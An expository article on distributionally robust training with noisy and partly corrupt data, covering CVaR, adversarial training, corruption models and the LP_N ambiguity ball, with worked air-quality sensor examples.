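# Distributionally robust training when some data points have been shifted by noise

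## Learning from data points that may have moved

Distributionally robust training methods fit a model when the training data may not follow the distribution on which the model has to perform well. They select the model with the best worst-case performance over a set of distributions that could underlie the data. One application is damaged data, where noise has moved some points a bounded distance and a small fraction of points may be worthless.

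Cheap air-quality sensors produce data of this kind. They suffer from bias, gradual drift as they age, and abrupt faults when hardware or communications fail. For *Data-Driven Calibration and Reference-Free Drift Detection for Multi-Modal Sensor Systems* (2026), Mohandas Sivakumar, Segers and colleagues ran five low-cost devices at two sites in Brussels. Nearby official monitoring stations supplied reference values for four pollutants, but the team had none for light, carbon monoxide and several other quantities. According to *Current Status and Prospects of Research on Sensor Fault Diagnosis*, a bias fault adds a constant to every reading, while a drift fault grows at a constant rate. A drifting sensor's error therefore stays within a fixed bound only if someone recalibrates the sensor in time.

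Some readings are meaningless. *Updated Smoke Exposure Estimate for Indonesian Peatland Fires* describes an outdoor monitor with two particle counters, one of which suddenly reported more than 3,000 micrograms per cubic metre and stayed above 1,000 until the study ended. The other counter still agreed with nearby monitors, and insects or dust had probably got into the faulty one. In *Calibration of PurpleAir PA-I and PA-II Monitors Using Daily Mean PM2.5 Concentrations*, 92.8% of about 83 million hourly averages from three US states met a requirement that precision be better than 20%. The other 7% or so were surely not all meaningless, but it is realistic to plan for a few per cent of readings being bad.

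Suppose someone trains a model on such readings to predict particle levels from the weather. A reading that is two units too high still carries information about the air, but the reading of 3,000 doesn't. With only one counter in the box, that reading might have been hard to tell from real smoke.

### Loss, and the average that training minimises

A *loss* is a number that measures how badly a model does on one data point. We write ℓ(θ, z) for the loss of the model with parameters θ at the point z. With squared error, a common choice in regression, a model that predicts 20 where the reading is 22 has a loss of (22 − 20)² = 4.

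The learner wants a low *expected loss*, which is the average loss over the distribution of undamaged data. Call this the *clean distribution* P, and write the expected loss as E_P[ℓ(θ, z)]. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows P. The learner has only n observed points z₁, …, zₙ, and so falls back on the *empirical distribution*, which gives each of them weight 1/n. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the standard way to train a model, chooses the θ that minimises the average loss under the empirical distribution:

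(1/n) · [ℓ(θ, z₁) + ℓ(θ, z₂) + … + ℓ(θ, zₙ)]

In work on decision-making the same recipe goes by the name of sample average approximation.

### Why the training loss comes out too low

The average training loss of the model ERM chooses is usually lower than its later loss, because a search over many models tends to end at one that does well on this particular sample partly by luck. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list four names for this effect from different fields, including "the optimizer's curse" and overfitting. Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, attribute the gap between training loss and later loss to the finite sample, noise, and wholly corrupt points.

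The finite sample would cause error even if every reading were perfect. If two classes are equally common, a sample may still contain more of one by chance, and ERM will then reduce error on that class while increasing it on the other. For a fixed model and independent points, the gap between the sample average and the expected loss is on the order of √(variance of the loss / n), so four times as much data halves it. For that reason, Bennouna and Van Parys call the finite sample perhaps the mildest of the three sources of error.

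Suppose each observed point is a clean point plus a shift from a *noise set* N, such as all vectors of length at most ε. Collecting more data may not remove the error these shifts cause. If every sensor reads two units high, a million readings give a very precise estimate of the wrong distribution. *Source-Space Coverage Outweighs Receptor Placement in Sparse Urban Emission Inversion* simulated tracing urban emissions back to their sources. The error in the estimated sources rose from 0.383 with reference-grade instruments to 1.067 with uncalibrated cheap ones. Much of the problem came from a persistent error in each sensor's gain (the factor by which it scales the true value), which did not average out with more varied weather.

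However, a learner who knows the distribution of the noise can remove its effect by deconvolution, which works back from the noisy distribution to the clean one. *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance* (2023) relies on this, and proves that its solution converges to the clean-data solution as the sample grows. The approach may suit privacy-preserving noise, whose distribution can be known because someone adds it on purpose. Bennouna and Van Parys assume that the learner knows only the noise set, and under that assumption more data do not help.

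More data also doesn't help with meaningless readings. If they make up 5% of a sample of a thousand, they will make up about 5% of a sample of a million. The *observed distribution*, P^c, is the distribution of the data after noise and contamination. As n grows, the empirical distribution approaches P^c, so ERM gets steadily better at minimizing the expected loss under P^c, which differs slightly from the distribution of the clean data.

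### Random, oblivious and adaptive damage

A random shift is drawn from a probability distribution and does not depend on the model being trained. An adversarial shift is the shift in the noise set that maximizes the model's loss. The adversary is usually a device for proofs rather than a real opponent. The maximum loss over the noise set is at least as large as the average loss, so a guarantee against every shift in the set also covers random shifts drawn from it.

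Worst-case training is pessimistic. In the earlier example, the model predicts 20 where the reading is 22. Suppose the true value lies up to one unit either side of the reading. At worst the true value is 23 and the loss is 9. If the true value is equally likely to be 21 or 23, the expected loss is the average of 1 and 9, which is 5. Worst-case training assumes that every reading errs at once in the direction that hurts the model most, and it may give up accuracy to guard against a coincidence that independent random noise would almost never produce. A valid upper bound is easy to find, since, as Bennouna and Van Parys point out, a predicted loss of infinity is always safe. They look instead for the smallest bound that holds against all damage of the stated kind. When the actual damage is random, even that bound can be well above the true loss.

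It also matters whether the corruption happens before the learner draws the sample (*oblivious*) or after (*adaptive*). Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, give a standard example of each. Their oblivious adversary replaces the clean distribution with any other that differs from it on at most a fraction η of the probability, and the learner samples from the replacement. Their adaptive adversary sees the n clean points and can change up to ηn of them arbitrarily. Under oblivious corruption, the number of bad points is random. If each of 100 independent points has a 5% probability of corruption, more than five are bad about 38% of the time. The adaptive adversary can corrupt at most five of the 100, but it chooses which ones after seeing the sample.

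An adaptive adversary, who corrupts the data after seeing the sample, has a limited advantage over an oblivious one, who doesn't see it first. Blanc and Valiant prove that any algorithm that copes with an oblivious adversary also copes with the corresponding adaptive one if it receives a larger sample and runs on a random part of it. The required sample size is polynomial in the original, but their general bound grows with the fourth power, so an algorithm that needs 100 points might need something like 100 million, before other factors. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) shows that some increase is sometimes unavoidable, because testing a distribution's mean can take strictly more samples under adaptive corruption than under oblivious corruption. Blanc and Valiant also cite a later example of a learning task on an infinite domain that can be solved with a finite sample when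 an oblivious adversary adds points, but not when an adaptive one does.

Data can be damaged in training or at test time. A model trained on readings from accurate instruments and then run on a drifting sensor gets damaged inputs at test time. A model trained on the drifting sensor's readings but meant to predict true pollution levels has damaged training data, so it has to achieve low loss on P by learning from points drawn from P^c. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) treats the two problems separately, since a model can face both. The mathematics still overlaps. Bennouna and Van Parys describe a damaged training point as a clean point plus a bounded shift or, with small probability, an arbitrary point, and *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the same formula for shifts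 in distribution.

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, argue that a learner should be pessimistic about shifts that come after training, because it can only prepare for the worst, but can be optimistic about damage that has already happened, because it can try to undo it. Bennouna and Van Parys are pessimistic about existing damage too, because they assume nothing about P that would let them recognise an outlier.

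### Guarding against a set of distributions

*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) turns that pessimism into a training objective. The learner specifies an *ambiguity set*, the set of distributions to guard against, and solves

minimise over θ the maximum, over all Q in the ambiguity set, of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)].

Suppose model A has an expected loss of 1 under the empirical distribution and 5 under some other distribution in the set, while model B has 2 and 3. ERM picks A, while DRO picks B because its worst-case loss is lower.

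Kuhn and colleagues credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so later authors often used the set of all distributions within some distance of the empirical one. A larger set makes the method more cautious. If the set contains only the empirical distribution, DRO is ERM. If it contains every distribution, the learner ignores the data and minimises the *maximum loss* M, the model's largest loss at any possible data point.

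When data are damaged, the natural ambiguity set contains every distribution that could have been the clean distribution P, given the observed distribution P^c and the stated limits on the damage. Since this set includes P, the worst-case loss over it is at least the expected loss under P. If a finite sample is used in place of P^c, this guarantee needs an extra allowance for sampling error.

### Averaging the worst losses

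*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is an average of the highest losses. It comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev used it to choose portfolios in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. In the convention used here, CVaR at level α is the average over the worst 1−α fraction of losses.

If four data points have losses 1, 2, 4 and 9, their mean loss is 4. With α = 0.25, CVaR excludes the lowest loss and averages the rest, giving (2 + 4 + 9)/3 = 5. With α = 0.5, it averages the two highest losses, giving (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5. CVaR equals the mean at α = 0 and rises to the largest loss as α approaches 1.

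The cut may fall in the middle of a point. With α = 0.4, the worst 60% of four points amounts to 2.4 points, so the 9 and the 4 count in full, the 2 counts for four tenths, and the average is (9 + 4 + 0.8)/2.4 = 5.75. Rockafellar and Royset (2015), in *Superquantile/CVaR Risk Measures*, use this splitting to distinguish CVaR from two similar measures, "tail-VaR", which counts the borderline point whole and gives 5, and "mean shortfall", which omits it and gives 6.5. Rockafellar and Uryasev had earlier offered both terms as other names for CVaR, so in older work either term may mean CVaR.

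A formula that avoids sorting gives the same values. For a random loss L,

CVaR = minimum over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

With α = 0.25 and t = 2, the four losses exceed t by 0, 0, 2 and 7. The mean excess is 2.25. Dividing it by 0.75 gives 3, and adding t gives 5 again.

Authors define α differently. Rockafellar and Royset use it for the fraction of losses dropped, as do Bennouna and Van Parys. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, and Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use it for the fraction kept in the tail, which Kuhn and colleagues call β. For the four losses above, "CVaR at level 0.25" is 5 under the first convention and 9 under the second. Replacing α by 1−α converts between them.

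CVaR is an instance of DRO. In Liu and colleagues' formulation, an adversary redistributes weight among the training points, subject to a cap on the weight of any one point. In the convention used here, the cap is 1/((1−α)n), where n is the number of points. With four points and α = 0.25, the cap is one third, and the adversary does the most harm by putting a third of the weight on each of the points with losses 2, 4 and 9.

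For damaged data, α becomes the *contamination budget*, the largest fraction of points that the damage may affect. What counts as affected depends on the corruption model. The objective replaces each point's ordinary loss with its *inflated loss*, the model's largest loss at any point that a shift in the noise set can reach. Training then chooses the model that minimizes the average of the largest 1−α share of the inflated losses. When some points may be junk, Bennouna and Van Parys also include the remaining share α in the average, counted at the maximum loss M.

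## The worst loss near a data point

If the observed point is z and noise shifted it by u, the clean point is z − u. The exact definition of the inflated loss is therefore

ℓ^N(θ, z) = maximum of ℓ(θ, z − u) over all u in N for which z − u is a possible data point.

The minus sign matters when the noise is not symmetric about zero. Suppose a sensor always reads between 0 and 2 units too high. A reading of 22 then means a true value between 20 and 22, but adding the shift would mean searching between 22 and 24. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) writes the loss with a plus sign because the bounded noise there occurs at test time, and the search runs from a clean point to a noisy one. If the noise set is symmetric about zero, such as a ball centred there, both versions give the same value.

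The restriction to possible data points rules out shifts that could not have happened. For example, a concentration cannot be negative, so if the reading is 1 and the noise is at most 2 units in either direction, the true value lies between 0 and 3. If a model predicts 3, its worst squared loss is 9, at a true value of 0. Without the restriction, it would be 16, at −1. Dropping the restriction never lowers the inflated loss, so the result is still a safe bound. Since N contains zero, the inflated loss is never below the ordinary loss at the observed point.

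### One maximum per point

For a whole sample, the worst case is a joint choice of n shifts:

maximum over u₁, …, uₙ of (1/n) · [ℓ(θ, z₁ − u₁) + … + ℓ(θ, zₙ − uₙ)]

Each shift appears in only one term, and choosing one shift puts no limit on the others. The average can't exceed the average of the separate maxima, and it reaches that value if every point takes its own worst shift at once. The joint maximum is therefore the average inflated loss,

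(1/n) · [ℓ^N(θ, z₁) + … + ℓ^N(θ, zₙ)],

and n small searches replace one large one.

Choosing θ to minimise this average is *adversarial training*. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used it to protect image classifiers against small malicious changes to their inputs, and traced the formulation to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions. Bennouna and Van Parys apply the same objective to noise in the training data. Adversarial training is also a case of DRO because, as Bennouna and colleagues point out, the average inflated loss equals the largest expected loss over all distributions that result from moving the observed points within the noise set.

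The split requires that the shifts can vary freely from point to point. Suppose a model predicts 20 for two readings, 22 and 18, each of which may be off by one unit. The worst true values are 23 and 17, and both squared losses are 9. But if both readings come from one sensor with a constant bias, the true values must move together, to 23 and 19 or to 21 and 17, and the average loss is at most 5. The average inflated loss of 9 is still a valid bound, but it is nearly twice the actual maximum.

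### Exact formulas for linear models

For a linear model the maximum has a simple formula. Let a data point consist of inputs x and a target y, let the model predict θ·x, and suppose that noise shifts x by a vector u of length at most ε while y is exact. With absolute loss, the loss at the clean point is

|θ·(x − u) − y| = |(θ·x − y) − θ·u|.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, θ·u lies between −ε‖θ‖ and ε‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The loss therefore can't exceed |θ·x − y| + ε‖θ‖. A shift of length ε along the line of θ, in the direction that increases the existing error, reaches this value, so

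ℓ^N(θ, (x, y)) = |θ·x − y| + ε‖θ‖.

Suppose θ = (3, 4), which has length 5, and x = (1, 2), y = 10, ε = 0.2. The prediction is 11 and the ordinary loss is 1. The inflated loss is 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2. The worst clean input is (1.12, 2.16), where the model predicts 12.

The formula assumes that the set of possible points contains the worst clean input. Bennouna and Van Parys ensure this by making the set large enough. If the set excludes that input, the formula gives an upper bound instead.

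Squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers, so the same shift is worst for squared loss, and the inflated loss is (|θ·x − y| + ε‖θ‖)², or 4 in the example. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves this for noise measured in any norm, with ‖θ‖ replaced by the *dual norm*. The dual norm is the largest value of θ·u over shifts u of size 1.

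Classification works in much the same way. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model predict the sign of θ·x − b. The *margin* y(θ·x − b) is positive when the prediction is right, and the *hinge loss* is max(1 − margin, 0). A shift of length ε can lower the margin by at most ε‖θ‖, and the hinge loss never falls as the margin shrinks. The inflated loss is therefore

max(1 − margin + ε‖θ‖, 0).

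With the same θ, x and ε, and with b = 9.5 and y = +1, the margin is 1.5 and the ordinary loss is 0. The inflated loss is max(1 − 1.5 + 1, 0) = 0.5, which is the model's loss if the clean input was (0.88, 1.84). A point with a margin of 3 would have an inflated loss of 0, because no allowed shift brings its margin below 2.

### The link to norm regularisation

For absolute loss, the extra term ε‖θ‖ is the same at every point, so the average inflated loss is the ordinary training loss plus ε‖θ‖. Adding a multiple of a norm of θ to the training loss is called *norm regularisation*, a standard remedy for overfitting. People often choose the multiple by trial and error, but here it is ε, the radius of the noise.

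Bennouna and Van Parys call this ridge regularisation, although ridge regression usually penalises the square of the norm. With a convex loss, varying the strength of either penalty produces the same non-zero models, but the strength of a squared penalty no longer equals ε.

Bennouna and Van Parys credit the link to Huan Xu and co-authors, whom they also cite for a similar result about the *lasso*, which penalises ‖θ‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the parameters. Their version of the lasso result is not quite right. The original theorem, in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008), bounds the noise separately for each input feature, so that the shifts in that feature across the whole sample form a vector of length at most c. The largest possible length of the vector of prediction errors is then its length without noise plus c‖θ‖₁. Bennouna and Van Parys instead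 put a Euclidean bound on the shift of each data point. The results differ even for a single data point. In the example above, a Euclidean bound of 0.2 gives a worst error of 2, while the lasso formula gives 1 + 0.2 × (3 + 4) = 2.4. To reach 2.4, both inputs have to move by 0.2, which is a shift of length 0.28.

For classification, the average inflated hinge loss resembles the objective of the soft-margin *support vector machine*, which adds a norm penalty to the average hinge loss. But the support vector machine adds the penalty outside the maximum. With a penalty of ε‖θ‖ = 1, the point with margin 1.5 contributes 0 + 1 = 1 to the support vector machine's objective, compared with an inflated loss of 0.5. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, found the noise set that matches the support vector machine exactly. It limits the sum of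 the shift lengths over all points, and the match requires data that no linear classifier separates perfectly. In the worst case, the whole allowed shift then goes to one misclassified point, where each unit of lost margin adds a full unit of loss. They consider separate limits for each point too conservative, because every point can then have its worst shift at once.

For squared loss, the penalty doesn't separate as neatly from the loss, but the resulting models are similar. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten input variables, Ribeiro and colleagues found that adversarial training with a separate limit on each input gave almost the same coefficients as the lasso.

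Worst-case training doesn't always stop a model from fitting noise. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that if a linear model has more parameters than data points and the inputs are linearly independent, then for any radius up to some threshold, a model that passes through every observed point exactly minimises the adversarial training objective with squared loss. Of the many models that do so, training selects the one with the smallest dual norm, so the noise set only affects which of them is selected.

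### Searching for the maximum in neural networks

Neural networks have no such formula. Computing the exact worst-case loss is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note, so no known method does it quickly in every case. The usual substitute is *projected gradient ascent*, which most papers call projected gradient descent, or PGD, because it descends on the negative of the loss. For a noise set that lets each input move by up to ε, it works as follows:

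1. Start at a random point within the noise set around the observed input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, holding the model fixed.
3. Move every input value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any value has moved more than ε from where it started in the data, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and use the loss at the final point as the estimate of the inflated loss.

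For a linear model with absolute loss and a nonzero initial error, one step of size ε from the observed input would be enough to find the worst loss, because the best direction is the same everywhere in the set. In a neural network, the gradient changes along the way, so the search takes many short steps and may stop at a local maximum.

Mądry and colleagues looked for signs of this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers. That is encouraging, but they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out an isolated, much higher maximum that following gradients rarely reaches.

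In their experiments, the measured worst case also depended on how thoroughly they searched for it. One network for recognising handwritten digits classified 93.2% of images correctly after a 40-step search for damaging shifts, but only 89.3% after a search with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, increasing the search from 7 steps to 20 reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%.

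The exact inflated loss is never less than the loss at the clean point, but an estimate from below can be, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose the exact maximum is 6, the search finds 4, and the loss at the clean point is 5. The training objective then counts 4 for a point whose true loss is 5. Bennouna and colleagues state their robustness certificate for the exact inflated loss, but their training algorithm estimates that loss by gradient ascent, so the certificate does not strictly apply to the value the algorithm computes.

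*Certified training* instead uses an upper bound on the worst loss, so the guarantee still holds. The most successful methods use interval bound propagation, which starts with the range each input could take and computes a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer, up to the output. But the ranges can be much too wide, and according to Kaulen and colleagues, networks trained this way generally do far worse on clean data than ordinary ones.

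A learner could also train with gradient ascent and compute an upper bound only for the finished model. This may not help much, since *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes networks trained this way as resistant to attacks in practice but poorly suited to formal guarantees. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) compares certified bounds with the results of gradient search, and explains that any bound based on convex relaxation must become loose once the allowed Euclidean shift is large enough.

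### What the noise set asserts

All these guarantees depend on the noise set containing the shifts that actually occurred. Choosing the set requires assumptions about the noise, starting with how to measure its size. A Euclidean ball limits the total length of the shift, so a large error in one input further limits how large the others can be. The *infinity norm* limits each input separately, so all of them can reach the limit at once. For θ = (3, 4) and ε = 0.2, the added loss is 1 under the Euclidean norm and 1.4 under the infinity norm. The gap can be much larger in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a shift that moves each by ε has a Euclidean length of about 55ε.

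The errors a ball allows also depend on the units of the inputs. If the inputs are temperature in degrees and air pressure in pascals, a ball of radius 1 allows an error of one degree or one pascal, and one pascal is about a hundred-thousandth of normal air pressure. Xu and colleagues observe in their paper on support vector machines that standard regularisation implicitly assumes noise of equal size in all directions. Rescaling the inputs before training changes that assumption.

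If the radius is too small, the region searched may exclude the clean point and the bound can fail, while too large a radius makes the data uninformative. Mądry and colleagues point out that if every pixel can move by more than half its range, any image can become uniformly grey. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar limit for linear regression. Above a certain radius, the best model under adversarial training with squared loss sets all parameters to zero. For a single data point and Euclidean noise, that radius is the length of x, which is just large enough that the clean input could have been zero.

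The noise set also specifies whether targets can move. The formulas above assume that they can't, which suits noisy inputs with reliable labels. In the air-quality example, however, the reading y is noisy. If y may be off by up to a units and the inputs are exact, the inflated absolute loss is |θ·x − y| + a. The added term doesn't depend on θ, so training selects the same model as ERM. With squared loss, the inflated loss is (|θ·x − y| + a)², and training can select a different model.

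Errors in class labels are harder to treat as bounded noise, because a label can only change by flipping. A noise set that allows one label to flip allows them all to flip at once. The inflated hinge loss is then 1 + |θ·x − b| + ε‖θ‖, whatever label the learner observed, and the model that minimises it has θ = 0 and b = 0. Protecting against a few wrong labels therefore requires a limit on how many points are wrong, which the contamination budget sets.

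## What the contamination budget counts

Authors mean different things by "at most a fraction α of the points are damaged", so the same contamination budget can allow very different clean distributions.

Suppose a city has 20 air monitors. Today 18 read 10 units and two read 50. Noise can shift a reading by up to 2 units either way, and true levels lie between 0 and 500. The contamination budget is 5%, or one monitor. The number of sites that could truly be above 40 depends on the corruption model.

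### Three corruption models

In the *partial noise model*, at most a fraction α of the points have moved, each by a shift in the noise set, and the others are exact. At least 19 of the 20 readings are then exact, and the other is within 2 units of the true value, so exactly two of the 20 sites are above 40. A network of monitors would produce such data if most were accurate but a few were overdue for recalibration, and nobody knew which. In terms of distributions, Q could be the clean distribution if we can turn P^c into Q by moving at most a fraction α of the probability, none of it further than the noise set allows.

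In the *addition model*, noise may shift every point, and a fraction α of the observed points don't belong in the data at all. For example, one of the monitors might be in a kitchen but be registered as outdoor. The other 19 readings then measure outdoor air to within 2 units. If the kitchen monitor is one of the two that read 50, one of the 19 outdoor sites (5.3%) is above 40. Otherwise, two of the 19 (10.5%) are.

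The observed distribution is then a mixture,

P^c = (1 − α) · P̃ + α · R,

where P̃ is the clean distribution after noise and R is any distribution of junk. To list the possible clean distributions, the learner would remove a share α of the probability from P^c in every possible way, rescale the rest to a total of 1, and undo every possible noise. Data with less junk fit the same formula, because R may partly coincide with P̃.

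Kuhn and colleagues trace the version without noise to Peter Huber's 1964 work. The budget is a share of the observed data, not of the real data. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021), an adversary with budget η who sees n real points can therefore add up to nη/(1 − η) more, rounded down. With 95 real points and a budget of 5%, the adversary can add five junk points, for a total of 100.

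The mixture formula also describes contamination that appears after training. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, study a learner who has clean data but expects a fraction of future points to be arbitrary. The ambiguity set then consists of the mixtures. A learner with contaminated training data instead sees the mixture and needs the set of distributions that could be its clean part, and only this second set leads to CVaR. Chen and colleagues describe the first set as adding probability at the worst points and the second as deleting probability where the loss is low.

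In the *replacement model*, noise may again shift every point, and arbitrary points replace up to a fraction α of the real ones. For example, heavy smoke might clog a monitor so that it reads 10 whatever the air is like. Its site still belongs to the city, but the reading carries no information about the air there. Of the 20 true levels, 19 are within 2 units of their readings, and the other could be anything from 0 to 500. Between one and three of the 20 sites, or 5% to 15%, are above 40.

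Unlike addition, replacement removes part of the clean distribution from the observed data. How much this matters depends on which points are lost. If monitors failed regardless of the air around them, the surviving readings would still be a fair sample of the clean distribution, and the observed distribution would fit the addition model. If smoke causes the failures, the dirtiest sites are missing. A learner who can't rule out failures of this second kind needs the replacement model.

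Wrong labels are another common case. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) deals with data in which the inputs are intact but some targets are arbitrary. The corruption may depend on the inputs, as when annotators make most of their mistakes on blurred images. The replacement model covers this case but is more pessimistic than necessary, because it also lets the affected points' inputs be arbitrary.

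### How the models compare

For the same noise set and budget, addition allows every clean distribution that partial noise allows, and replacement allows every one that addition allows. Exact points are a special case of noisy ones, and noise alone is a case of addition in which the junk is distributed like the real data. Addition is a case of replacement in which the lost points were distributed like the surviving ones. A bound that is valid under replacement is therefore valid under the other two models, though it may be much too high.

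The budget α also means something different in the partial noise model. At α = 0, that model treats all the data as exact, so training reduces to ERM. It gives adversarial training only at α = 1, whereas the other two models give it at α = 0 because they still allow noise in every point. Someone who takes "α = 0.05" from a paper and applies it under the wrong model could therefore protect against almost no noise, or against far more than intended.

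For some tasks, addition and replacement differ only moderately. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) study how many samples a learner needs to tell two known distributions apart under contamination without bounded noise. Up to constant factors, replacement with budget ε requires at least as many samples as addition with budget ε, and at most as many as addition with budget 2ε. For example, 5% replacement requires at most a constant factor more samples than 10% addition. They also prove that it makes little difference whether the adversary sees the sample before corrupting it. Up to constant factors, the number of samples needed under adaptive corruption lies between the numbers needed under oblivious corruption with a slightly smaller and a slightly larger budget.

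A factor-of-two difference in the budget can still matter a lot. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct distributions for which a tiny increase in the budget raises the required sample size by a polynomial factor. They also give cases where a test designed for a budget that is slightly too small fails completely, with its two error probabilities summing to nearly 1 as the sample grows.

Doubling the budget also doesn't turn a bound on expected loss under addition into one under replacement. Under replacement, the missing points may lie where the model does worst, so if the loss has no upper limit, the worst-case expected loss is infinite for every positive α. Under addition, it can remain finite because every real point is close to an observed one. The two-distribution problem avoids this difficulty because the learner already knows both candidates.

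### Couplings and the distance LP_N

Bennouna and Van Parys describe the possible clean distributions under replacement by measuring how much probability has to move too far to turn one distribution into another. The definition uses a *coupling* of two distributions, a joint distribution of pairs (z, z′) in which z alone follows the first distribution and z′ alone follows the second. Kuhn and colleagues compare the two distributions to piles of sand. A coupling is then a plan for reshaping one pile into the other, which lists how much sand goes from each place to each other place. There are usually many such plans.

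Let z be an observed point and z′ a clean one. The shift between them is z − z′, and noise can explain it if it lies in N. The distance is

LP_N(P^c, Q) = minimum, over all couplings of P^c and Q, of the probability that z − z′ lies outside N.

Suppose the observed readings are 10, 20, 30 and 40, each with probability one quarter, and a candidate clean distribution gives equal probability to 11, 21, 31 and 90. Noise is again at most 2 units. If we pair the values in order, only 40 and 90 are more than 2 units apart. That pair has probability 0.25, so the distance is at most 0.25. No other coupling can give a smaller value, because the candidate puts a quarter of its probability at 90 and no observed reading is within 2 units of 90. The distance is therefore exactly 0.25.

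LP_N does not depend on how far the last reading moved, so a true value of 43 or 490 would have given the same distance as 90. The transport cost is zero for moving probability within the noise set and one per unit of probability for moving it any further. In the partial noise model, the cost is zero for probability that stays put and one per unit for a shift within the noise set, and longer shifts are not allowed. In both models, α is the maximum total transport cost that the learner assumes the contamination can have.

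LP_N is not a distance in the usual sense, because it is zero between any two distributions when noise alone can turn one into the other. It also depends on the order of its arguments if the noise set isn't symmetric. For example, if a sensor reads between 0 and 2 units too high, a true value of 20 can be observed as 22, but a true value of 22 cannot be observed as 20.

### The set of possible clean distributions

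Suppose all the noise lies in N and the probability of replacement is less than α. By Theorem 2.1 of Bennouna and Van Parys, the possible clean distributions are then exactly those Q with LP_N(P^c, Q) < α, where P^c is the observed distribution. They form a ball of radius α around P^c.

For the first direction of the proof, suppose that P is the true clean distribution. The damage pairs each clean point with the observed point it became, which gives a coupling of P^c and P. The shift can lie outside N only if the point was replaced, which happens with probability less than α, so P is in the ball.

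For any distribution Q in the ball, some coupling of P^c and Q puts less than α of the probability on shifts outside N. If we treat every pair drawn from that coupling with a shift outside N as a replacement, and attribute all other differences to noise, we get a permitted form of damage that turns Q into P^c. The learner therefore cannot rule out Q. In the example with four readings, a budget of 30% keeps the candidate with a value of 90, while a budget of 20% excludes it.

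The proof holds even if the noise, the replacements and the clean data are dependent, for example if monitors drift more in hot weather and fail more often in smoke. But a learner who knows that failures are unrelated to the true levels, or that inputs are always intact, can rule out some distributions in the ball. The ball is the exact set of possible distributions only for a learner who knows nothing beyond the observed distribution, the noise set and the budget.

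The theorem is about distributions, but the same distance also works for samples. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) defines oblivious and adaptive corruption for any measure of the change. With LP_N as the measure, α limits the probability that a point is replaced under oblivious corruption and the fraction of points replaced under adaptive corruption.

### No smaller bound is always valid

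Because the ball contains the clean distribution, a model's largest expected loss over the ball is never less than its true expected loss. Theorem 2.3 of Bennouna and Van Parys shows that this is the smallest prediction with that guarantee. Suppose a rule predicts a loss from a model and an observed distribution, and its prediction is never too low, whatever the clean distribution and the permitted damage. Then for every model and every observed distribution, its prediction is at least the worst-case loss over the ball.

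This follows from the second half of the previous proof. Suppose a rule predicts a loss of 4 for some model and some P^c, but the worst-case loss over the ball is 5. Then the ball contains a distribution Q under which the model's expected loss is above 4. Permitted damage could have turned Q into P^c, in which case the rule's prediction would have been too low.

The result is about predicted losses. The model with the smallest worst-case loss may not have the smallest loss on the actual clean data, and an ERM model may do better if the damage was mild. The result also doesn't cover rules that use further knowledge. For example, a learner who knows that the clean distribution has bounded variance can sometimes justify predicting a lower loss.

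As stated, both theorems require the probability of replacement to be strictly less than α, while the training objective takes the maximum over the closed ball, where LP_N is at most α. The difference is slight, but it matters for small samples. With 20 readings and a budget of 5%, the theorems cover only the case where no reading is replaced, although the ball allows one replacement.

For distributions, the worst-case expected loss is the same whether or not the ball of radius α around P^c includes its boundary, as long as α is positive and the loss is bounded. If a distribution Q is at distance exactly α from P^c, mixing it with a small share t of P^c gives a distribution at distance at most (1 − t)α, which is less than α. As t shrinks to zero, the mixture's expected loss approaches that of Q. The published proof of Theorem 2.3 moves from one ball to the other without this step.

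The strict version is vacuous at α = 0. No probability is less than zero, so the ball is empty and every rule satisfies the guarantee, even one that always predicts a loss of zero. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, prove a version of the first theorem with "at most" in place of "less than", for noise sets that consist of all shifts up to a given length. That version covers pure noise. It relies on the noise set including its boundary, which guarantees that some coupling attains the minimum in the definition of the distance.

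### A local shift followed by a global replacement

Aolaritei and colleagues use the ball to describe changes between training and test data, and they prove that every distribution in it can arise in two steps. First, each bit of probability moves by at most ε. Then a share of at most α moves anywhere. In the example with four readings, the first step changes 10, 20, 30 and 40 to 11, 21, 31 and 40, and the second changes 40 to 90.

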